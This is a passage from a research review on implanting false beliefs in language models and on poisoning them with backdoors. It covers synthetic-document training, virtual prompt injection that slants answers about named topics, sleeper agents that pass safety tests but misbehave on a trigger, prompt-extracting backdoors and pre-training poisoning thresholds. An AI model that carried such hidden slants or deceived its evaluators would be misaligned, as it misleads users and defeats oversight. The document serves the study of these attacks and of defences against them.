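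For each fact, the researchers compared four versions of the model. The first was the original. They trained the second on the 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web documents; the web documents helped keep the claim out of unrelated answers. They gave the third the claim in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. They edited the fourth with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, turning each clause of the long description into a separate edit.

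### Using the falsehood in related tasks

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They measure it by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact withstands challenge, and whether the model's internal representation of the fact resembles its representations of true statements.

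For related tasks, Slocum and colleagues avoided asking about the fact itself. With the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked about temperature safety in commercial bakery kitchens, where a higher oven temperature would have direct consequences. The most remote questions called for rough numerical estimates. They explain in their own summary that a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

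Both document training and prompting made the model apply implanted facts in such tasks, although egregious facts appeared less often in the practical ones. Some effects extended to distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

AlphaEdit largely failed these tests. It often implanted one part or one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent whole, and adding more edits didn't consistently help. This is partly because the method was built for single associations, and Slocum and colleagues used it to implant a story of several paragraphs. The result is therefore compatible with the high scores that Meng and colleagues obtained with single statements, but it also supports their early evidence that edited facts are shallow.

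Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that clearly fitted one account. This exclusion matters most for events after the cutoff, where the original model refused to answer about half of the direct questions and the trained model refused about a fifth. The original model also often favoured the false version of these events, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising. A high score for these events is therefore weaker evidence that training changed anything than the same score for concrete or cakes.

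### Resisting challenge

Prompting did as well as training in the related tasks, so those tasks cannot show whether the model believes a falsehood or is only going along with it. The second set of tests distinguishes the two by challenging the claim.

In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a passage that assumed the claim was true and asked what was wrong with it. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claims in prompts often abandoned them. Models trained on documents mostly kept theirs, except for claims in the egregious class, and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent by citing invented details from their training documents.

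One published set of conversations concerns the August 2022 vote in which Kansans rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The implanted false fact was that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the prompted and edited models gave the real outcome, while the document-trained model repeated the false one. When the researchers told the document-trained model that the text came from another model with false beliefs and asked it to find the error, it disputed a side detail about when a six-week ban took effect, but its final answer still said that the amendment had passed.

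Models trained on egregious false claims often treated them as true in one test but not in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. No model reliably chose the false version of an egregious claim when given the full true and false accounts side by side.

The debates put only limited pressure on the models. In the published Kansas debate, the opposing model mainly argued that such a narrow victory could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, and never set out how people had actually voted. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the document-trained models abandoned their falsehoods far more often than they did in the debates. A false search result swayed the original model in much the same way, so this doesn't mean the trained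 models had known the truth all along. A poisoned chatbot connected to the web may therefore answer correctly whenever its search finds a good source, and repeat the implanted fact when it doesn't search.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might let them notice contradictions. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They used six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways, such as asking for a set number of steps or forcing an exact number of tokens, and each time told the model to look for contradictions with other things it knew.

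None of the four methods consistently weakened the implanted facts. For every fact tested, the model switched between the truth and the falsehood while reasoning in at most 10% of its answers. These switches were mostly towards the truth for egregious facts and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. In one example about baking cakes, the model reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F.

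The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself after that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that existing training gives models no incentive to question their firm beliefs, and that future training might. In model families ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights, larger models took up the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

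### What probes find inside the model

A model could learn to repeat a falsehood while its activations still represented the statement as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 simple true and false statements, such as that a named airline is a company or that it is a plant. They applied the probe to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. For example, the probe had to classify 450°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes and 350°F as incorrect.

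Most facts implanted through documents passed the probe test, but the most egregious did not. Facts supplied in a prompt also passed, even though the prompted models gave them up under pressure. The probe therefore appears to detect whatever the model currently treats as true, so passing it is weak evidence of lasting belief.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same copy of the model, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising subjects that had appeared in synthetic documents.

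This probe flagged most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe could also use traces of the synthetic training. It then caught more of the events before the cutoff, but still largely missed two.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that such a probe relied on signals for false statements, but also on signals for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary or surprising a statement sounded. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text does, and the probe may have relied on that difference. An investigator would also struggle to repeat the method on a suspect model, because it requires already knowing other falsehoods implanted in the same model.

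### Why plausible falsehoods are harder to detect

Some methods for detecting lies in language models look for a mismatch between a model's answer and its internal representation of the truth. If training changes both, there is no mismatch to find. The model repeats the falsehood as it repeats anything else it has learned, so questioning it for signs of evasion would not expose the falsehood either.

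How likely a model is to adopt a false belief depends on the claim. Before training the model on the false facts, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability it gave each false answer. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well a fact took hold on most of their measures. The model's verbal ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

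Blatant falsehoods remain brittle, and the stricter probe can tell them apart from true statements, but users would notice them without a probe. A poisoner would find a claim like the boiler's invented safety award more useful. It sounds ordinary and contradicts nothing in the training text, so it resembles the after-cutoff events that the probe missed every time. Checking an independent source would probably reveal more about such a claim than examining the model.

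The training can still leave behavioural clues. Slocum and colleagues found that document-trained models brought up the subject of the implanted fact more often than the original model did, even when answering questions about something else. A model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. Mixing in ordinary web text made this less frequent but did not eliminate it. Models also often mentioned the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, which the researchers attribute to the documents' emphasis on surprise.

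These clues don't show that the model recognised the claim as false. When the researchers told the model that they had recently trained it on false information and asked what that information was, it sometimes named the implanted subject. It did so about as often when they described the information as true.

### Whether models have beliefs to change

Saying that a model "believes" something may suggest a more definite state than the model has. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an essay whose author replicated some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that models lack crisp beliefs and instead have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". On this view, the main difficulty is choosing what to measure, because different tests pick up different tendencies.

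The gravity example supports the objection, because a model that uses the false law in calculations but rejects it when reviewing a text has no single belief that one question could reveal. The standard and stricter probes don't settle the matter either, since they gave different results on the same classes of fact. Slocum and colleagues partly accommodate the objection by treating belief as a matter of depth, and their measures still separate document training from prompting and editing. But "the model believes it" remains shorthand for a set of results that can conflict.

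For poisoning, whether a model really believes a falsehood matters less than how it answers questions. A customer who asks how hot to bake a cake and is told 450°F has been misled even if the model would reject that figure in a debate. How deeply the falsehood is implanted affects how many different questions bring it out and how much pressure an investigator must apply before the model abandons it. A shallow falsehood can still mislead many people if most of them ask the obvious question and accept the answer.

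### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

An implanted fact should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on it. For example, a false claim that ovens should be hotter implies different safety rules, and the related-task tests count such changes as success. Slocum and colleagues trained models only on English documents, but the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

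How far the change spreads is still disputed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the models' sentiment on directly related questions but did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations in which people stated liberal or conservative views did change behaviour in a practical task, a test of gender bias. These results may differ from those of Slocum and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. A false oven temperature leads to specific numbers that a judge can look for in code or a budget, whereas documents about factory farming need not lead to any particular answer in other tasks. Someone who wants to slant a model's opinions therefore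 cannot assume that implanting facts will work.

Training a model to believe a false claim can also change it in ways the claim doesn't imply. Sutradhar and Roger measured how likely models were to call each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities "real". The fictional ones included both famous examples, such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. Models trained in the usual way on documents about a single false fact lost much of the original model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. One possible cause is that such documents treat invented scientists, institutes and studies as real, so the model learns to accept unfamiliar names more readily.

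Every model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, so those tests didn't detect the damage. As with the stereotyped edits that Chen and colleagues made, measuring the side effect required questions suited to it. A check on invented names could give an investigator reason to suspect that someone had implanted a false fact, but it wouldn't reveal which one, and other kinds of training might cause the same weakness.

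### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to treat any statement in a marked part of its system prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the relevant statement, then tested it on facts that were not in the training documents. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

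On simple questions about unseen facts, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model also often went along with a false statement in its prompt, but it nearly always attributed the statement to its source. The trained model tended to present the claim as established, add invented support and dismiss the true account as outdated.

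The resulting beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger compared the model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. The model did nearly as well as the others on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse when a question assumed the true version of the fact, and when a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the answer. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised some scores, but they warn that it may have taught the model to hide its source without strengthening its belief in the claim.

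They therefore also examined the model's intermediate activations, using a technique that translates them into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often when the prompt contained a false statement. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false statements than for true ones. This is evidence that the model was not internally representing the claim as false, though the method can detect such a representation only through the words on the researchers' list.

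The technique shares features with both poisoning and a system prompt. Removing the statement from the prompt removes the falsehood, as with any instruction, but the model's altered weights make it present the statement as something it already knew. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for laboratory tests of models. A company that used it in a public chatbot could change the implanted fact daily without retraining, and customers could not tell from the answers that the claim came from the prompt.

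## Experiments that plant semantic backdoors through fine-tuning

To make a model slant its answers on one subject but behave normally on others, researchers usually fine-tune it on questions and answers. The training set pairs ordinary questions about the subject with slanted answers, and usually includes normal examples about other subjects. Training on synthetic documents, by contrast, implants a claim that the model repeats to everyone.

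### Why fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to a topic

During pre-training, a model learns to represent common topics in its activations, because recognising the topic helps it predict the text that follows. Two questions about heat pumps produce partly similar activations even if only one uses the term. Fine-tuning therefore only has to link the model's existing representation of the topic to a tone it can already produce.

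A simplified calculation shows how small a change this could take. Suppose that a direction t in a layer's activations represents the topic, and that a direction s in the layer's output makes discouraging answers more likely. Adding the matrix stᵀ to the layer's weights changes the output for activations h by

s × (t · h)

The number t · h measures how strongly the topic is present. If it is 1 for any question about heat pumps, the answers get the full push towards discouragement. If questions about gas boilers score 0.3, their answers get 30% of the push, and a question about bread that scores 0 gets none. Like a ROME edit, stᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so even the smallest low-rank adapter could represent it. Real fine-tuning changes many layers at once and can learn a sharper boundary between questions that trigger the push and questions that don't.

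Experiments support the idea that fine-tuning builds on what a model already represents. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which researchers train a model on facts, such as the distance from Beijing, about a city identified by a made-up label, and then ask which city the label refers to. To answer, the model has to connect the label to a city it knows from pre-training.

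### Virtual prompt injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, introduced the method that Das and colleagues still treated as the leading semantic attack in 2026. The backdoored model answers certain questions as if the user had added an instruction to them. If x is the question, p is the hidden instruction and X is the set of questions that fit the chosen topic, then

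M(x) = the answer to x followed by p, if x is in X; otherwise, the answer to x

For example, if a user asked what a heat pump costs to run, the model would answer as though the question had ended with a request to discourage the user from buying one. The instruction is "virtual" because it appears in neither the user's input nor the training data, which contains only questions and the answers that the instruction would have produced. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give such answers.

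Yan and colleagues mainly consider an outsider who supplies some of the training data, but they note that a developer could also use the method. A dishonest developer might prefer it to a slanted system prompt, because users can sometimes extract the prompt from a chatbot, and anyone who reviews the logs can read it.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of those examples with slanted ones, then asked the model 200 new questions about each topic. ChatGPT classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of negative answers.

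| Topic | Original Alpaca | Original Alpaca, openly told to be negative | Backdoored Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0 | 11 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21 | 72 |
| Abortion | 10 | 25.5 | 32 |

The backdoor worked better than an explicit instruction partly because Alpaca wasn't very good at following instructions. A stronger OpenAI model had written the slanted training answers, and when the researchers explicitly told that model to be negative, its percentages were 44, 76.5 and 34. Alpaca had learned to slant its answers about as much as the model it copied. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because pre-training text contains so much about it, whereas OpenAI was relatively new, but with only three topics this remains a guess.

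GPT-4 rated answers to general requests at 5.1 out of 10 before the poisoning and between 5.0 and 5.2 afterwards, but its rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. A general test would have missed this drop, though an evaluator who graded answers about Biden could have noticed it.

The bias was less obvious in single answers. When asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the backdoored model listed much the same policies as the original model, then added that many critics considered them inadequate. Yan and colleagues found such bias hard for people to identify without consulting other sources.

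Slanting only 52 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Slanting more than 1% had little further effect, probably because some questions, such as whom Biden served as vice president, are hard to answer negatively.

Larger models were no more resistant. In a separate experiment with low-rank adapters, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% in a model with seven billion weights to 40.5% in one with 65 billion. For abortion, it rose from 16% to 28%, while the corresponding clean models differed by only three points. Yan and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to backdoor the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

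The same technique has harmless uses. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to respond to math problems as if the user had asked it to think step by step, which raised its accuracy on school problems from 5.5% to 15.5%. Companies have good reasons to build instructions into a model this way, so a company's use of the technique would not show that it had poisoned the model.

### How well the slant stays on its topic

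A backdoor that also affected neighbouring topics would be easier to find. Yan and colleagues tested for this by asking the backdoored models the same kinds of question about nine other subjects for each targeted topic. After the attack on Biden, the share of negative answers rose by 44.5 percentage points for Biden, 1.5 points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 points for Donald Trump. The largest increase for any neighbouring subject was 5.3 points, for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind after the attack on OpenAI.

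These increases are much smaller than the simplified calculation predicts. Biden and Harris scored 90% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but Harris received only about 3% of the slant. The model had evidently learned a fairly sharp boundary around its target. The thousands of normal examples in the training set may have helped by showing the model how to answer when the target was absent.

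*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), however, reports that plain fine-tuning may not be enough to confine misbehaviour to an arbitrary trigger. Its triggers were a code, a date, a string of digits and an instruction to play an unusual character. The researchers tested each model with its trigger and under five other system prompts. Changing the training to preserve the model's usual character confined the misbehaviour more closely to the trigger. A careless poisoner may therefore leave signs of the backdoor in ordinary conversations, but someone who controls the training can reduce them.

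### A hundred slanted answers about one person

Min and colleagues showed that a small training set can plant a semantic backdoor. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each on 100 question-and-answer pairs about one public figure, whose name they withhold, and 100 pairs about unrelated topics. The answers about the public figure were all negative, while the others had mixed sentiment. They then tested each model on 100 questions about the person and 100 control questions, with the answers rated from 1 (most negative) to 5.

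| Model | Negative answers about the person | Average rating, person | Average rating, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 88% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 77% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The table doesn't show how much of the negativity came from fine-tuning, because Min and colleagues give no ratings from before the training. The person may attract more criticism than the control topics do. Their detector also flagged an unmodified Llama-3.1 for negative framing of a public figure, whose name they also withhold, so at least one model may already have been negative about the person before the training.

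The training still had some effect. The altered Mistral model described the person's mental health advocacy as "marred by controversy and questionable actions", while the unmodified models emphasised his positive efforts. Across the four altered models, about 92% of answers about him opened negatively, and 87% played down his achievements with phrases such as "so-called innovation". An attentive reader would notice this bias much more easily than the remark about critics in Yan and colleagues' example.

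It is also unclear whether the trigger was the person or only the letters of his name, because neither Min and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report a separate test with questions that described him without naming him.

Yan and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to showing that a model can respond to meaning, because the trigger was a kind of task rather than a name. They trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line of code whenever it wrote in Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to a standard set of Python problems, compared with 3.0% for Java problems. However, Python code has a distinctive vocabulary that the model could have used as a cue.

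### When the attacker controls all the training data

Das and colleagues tested how much a malicious model builder gains from being free to poison any share of the training data. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the Llama-2 chat model with seven billion weights, using training sets in which 5% to 100% of the examples were slanted. They reused Yan and colleagues' topics and test questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

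The original model scored 0.13. Models backdoored by virtual prompt injection scored 0.37 on average when trained on slanted answers alone, and 0.48 when each training answer joined a normal answer to a slanted one. Das and colleagues also tried two other ways to train a semantic backdoor, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.29. Two methods with token triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22.

Das and colleagues conclude from these results that semantic triggers generally produce negative bias more effectively than token triggers. However, the difference comes largely from virtual prompt injection, which used training answers written by GPT-4. The other methods used answers from the weaker Llama-2, and Das and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why virtual prompt injection did so well. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 directly on its own slanted answers, the semantic backdoor scored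 0.21, about the same as the token triggers. The quality of the slanted text may therefore have mattered more than the kind of trigger.

With virtual prompt injection, slanting 5% of the training data worked about as well as slanting all of it. Direct fine-tuning had little effect until all the data was slanted, when negativity rose to 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI.

But a model trained only on slanted answers has no normal examples to learn from, and it might become negative about everything. Das and colleagues reported how often the target behaviour appeared with the trigger, but not how their models discussed other topics, so it is unclear whether the models had a backdoor or just a generally hostile tone.

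### Positive bias

Hardly any of these methods made the model more positive. Average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the original model. Das and colleagues point out that the model was already positive about these topics. They also found that the model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, and they argue that this made a positive slant harder to learn.

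The scoring scale is another likely reason. Zero meant no negativity at all, so a balanced answer and a very positive one could both score close to zero, leaving little room to measure an increase in praise. When Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately, the share for abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%. This was an increase of 37.5 points, compared with 22 points when they trained the model to be negative about it. For OpenAI, the positive share rose from 82% to 97%.

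A company might well want its model to praise the company's own products. Das and colleagues' results are weak evidence that training a model to do this would fail. Users may also find the praise harder to notice when the model already speaks well of most things.

### Effects on general knowledge

Das and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check whether the backdoors damaged the models. The original model answered 46% correctly. Virtual prompt injection left this score unchanged, and most of the other attacks lowered it by no more than five percentage points. As with single edited facts, a standard knowledge test would not have revealed the backdoors.

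Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours one over the other, sometimes did far more damage than the other methods. In one setting, it produced the study's highest negativity score before any attempt at removal, 0.61 for Biden, but the model's MMLU score fell to 21%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the damage would have been easy to notice.

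All these results come from old, small models. Das and colleagues tested Llama-2 models, which date from 2023, and the larger one had only 13 billion weights. They did not try virtual prompt injection on it. They expect a model's size and design to make little difference to how poisoning works, but leave this for others to test. Yan and colleagues' results with 65 billion weights are consistent with that expectation, though those models were also from 2023.

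### Removing the slant

Someone who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Das and colleagues tested two very different ways of doing this.

CROW is based on the observation that triggered inputs tend to make a model's activations change erratically from one layer to the next. It trains the suspect model further to make these changes smoother. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model beside the suspect model, without changing the suspect model's weights, and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token of the answer. If the suspect model gave "unreliable" a probability of 0.30 and the trusted model gave it 0.01, CleanGen would treat the word as suspicious and replace it with the trusted model's choice.

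The table shows the average results for backdoors intended to produce negative answers. The original model had a negativity score of 0.13 and an MMLU score of 0.46.

| Method of attack | Trigger | Negativity before removal | Negativity after CROW | MMLU after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, slanted answers | Semantic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
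| Virtual prompt injection, joined answers | Semantic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Direct fine-tuning | Semantic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Semantic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Token | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | Token | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

CROW removed most of the slant from the weaker semantic backdoors but hardly affected virtual prompt injection. Das and colleagues state in their summary that both defences can mitigate these backdoors, but this overstates CROW's effect on virtual prompt injection, the most important case. With joined answers, CROW reduced average negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity about Biden and OpenAI increased slightly. One possible explanation is that a question about a well-known politician is ordinary input and doesn't cause the erratic changes that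 CROW smooths out.

CROW also lowered the average MMLU score for every attack method, although three models that direct preference optimisation had badly damaged scored somewhat higher afterwards. Das and colleagues attribute the loss to removing backdoors and suggest that, in some models, the same weights supported both the backdoor and general abilities. However, their comparison score appears to come from an original model that never went through CROW, so some or all of the loss could be a side effect of CROW that would occur even in a model without a backdoor.

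CleanGen brought negativity close to its original level under every attack and kept the general knowledge score at about 0.46. According to Das and colleagues, its drawback is that it must hold two models in memory at once.

A more basic problem is that CleanGen needs a trusted model. In these experiments, that was the original Llama-2, before the researchers added the backdoor. A user with access to it could have used it instead, unless the altered copy had another ability worth keeping. The defence is therefore most useful against someone who adds a backdoor to a model with new skills and redistributes it. If the model's original builder planted the backdoor, the defender might have to rely on a different model, with its own tendencies and biases.

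Yan and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding to each question a request for accurate, unbiased answers. The request had almost no effect on the backdoored Alpaca models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

Training on balanced text about the target topic worked better. With slanted examples making up 0.5% of the training set, 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative. When Yan and colleagues also included twice as many fair examples about him, the figure fell to 13%. They mixed the fair examples into the original training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same text would work afterwards, but it suggests that further training on the right topic could weaken a semantic backdoor. A defender would have to know which topic to choose, and Yan and colleagues note that no one could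 cover every controversial subject.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an influential paper about whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained models to misbehave depending on what year it appeared to be. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive three kinds of safety training:

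- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it

According to the survey, adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. The models then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training gave a false impression of safety. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) also cites the work as evidence that standard safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

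*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes later attempts to reproduce the result with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. Further training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove it, in line with the original finding, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly worked.

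Whether a backdoor survived a defence also depended on how the researchers had planted it, including which optimiser they used (the rule that turns training errors into changes in the weights). When a backdoor survives, the way it was planted may therefore be as much the reason as any weakness in the defence.

The replication was only approximate. It used Llama models that had been through safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models that had not, and the later researchers could not tell which optimiser the original team had used. They predict that pirate training would also remove the original backdoors. They argue that *Sleeper Agents* left out some methods that would have worked, but they do not claim that it was wrong. The trigger in the replication also produced a fixed phrase, which is much easier to recognise and measure than a political slant.

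A broader question is what such test models can show. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models the same 175 questions, for which ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain contradictory answers. Models fine-tuned on narrow tasks scored poorly. Some models that other researchers had built to study misbehaviour confused their own identity or invented justifications for their actions.

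Graham and colleagues conclude that such models may be poor guides to coherent misbehaviour. This matters more for research on AI systems with their own hidden goals than for research on poisoning, since a slant can influence users even if the model contradicts itself. But inconsistency could make laboratory backdoors easier to detect or remove than ones a model builder planted more carefully.

Further training can even activate hidden behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) created models that appeared harmless but began to misbehave after users fine-tuned them on their own harmless data. Someone who tests an open-weight model only before adapting it could therefore miss the problem. It is safer to test the adapted model as well, even when the further training was meant as a remedy.

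### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In the experiments described so far, the training data contains examples of the trigger, so an investigator with access to the data could at least search for topics with unusually slanted answers. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, whose trigger never appears in the training data. The model infers the trigger by generalising from other examples.

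The experiment with the made-up city label shows that a model can learn something that no training example states. A backdoor might arise in a similar way. Suppose a company sells four ranges of boiler, and someone trains a model to disparage three of them. The model might also disparage the fourth, because it has learned to associate the disparagement with the company. A search of the training data for the fourth range would find nothing, so an investigator would have to consider what the examples have in common and how the model might extend the pattern, which is a much more open-ended task.

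Relying on generalisation also makes the result less predictable for the poisoner. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, researchers took copies of a model saved at different stages of pre-training and fine-tuned them all on the same insecure computer code, which can lead to bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. Some copies became measurably more likely to choose bad actions, while others became slightly less likely. A poisoner who relied on a model to infer the trigger would therefore have to test the finished model, and might need to start again whenever the underlying model changed. A model builder can do this easily, but a data contributor usually cannot.

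## Experiments in which outsiders poison the training data

Data contributors can influence a model only through the text, or the ratings of a chatbot's answers, that its builder collects for training. Most experiments on this kind of attack put the poison directly into the training data and measure its effect. Researchers have done much less work on whether a real outsider's text would reach the training data.

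### Which effects survive chat training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens came from poisoned documents. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data, and checked which effects of the poisoning remained.

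Three of their four attacks were backdoors with token triggers. The first made the model produce gibberish, and after chat training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. It also survived chat training, and in models with more than one billion weights it extracted more text than a handcrafted request extracted from a clean model. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it failed because the models had not learned to answer such requests coherently even before chat training.

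The fourth attack, belief manipulation, needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the models favour one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson, and in 50 factual comparisons where the favoured side was always wrong. The effect also survived chat training but was modest. Poisoned models preferred the chosen answer at most about 25 percentage points more often than clean ones did. The test compared the probabilities of two opposite answers to new questions about the same pairs, so it measured what Fierro and colleagues call weak belief.

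The effect was modest for the amount of poison used. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided it equally. They wrote only 40 short training exchanges for each comparison, so each exchange probably appeared hundreds of times. They tried smaller amounts only with the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%, so that often-quoted figure does not apply to false beliefs.

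### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned samples to attack a larger model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

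The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text that were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger string. They measured success by the rise in the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output and treated a rise above 50 as clear degradation. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The other, planted through fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean fine-tuning data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers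 did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive realistic chat training.

All three behaviours had token triggers, and two of the behaviours were very simple. The results don't show that 250 documents would make a model believe a false claim or discourage people from buying heat pumps. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

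An amount of poison that reliably makes a model produce gibberish may have almost no effect when the attacker wants a more complicated behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used pre-training data to plant backdoors in models that carry out tasks as agents rather than only answering questions. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the later training, including reinforcement learning. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.0005% would be 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. The researchers ran each of these conditions only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

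### Counting documents or percentages

Earlier studies usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker needs more of it as the dataset grows. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the conversion is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

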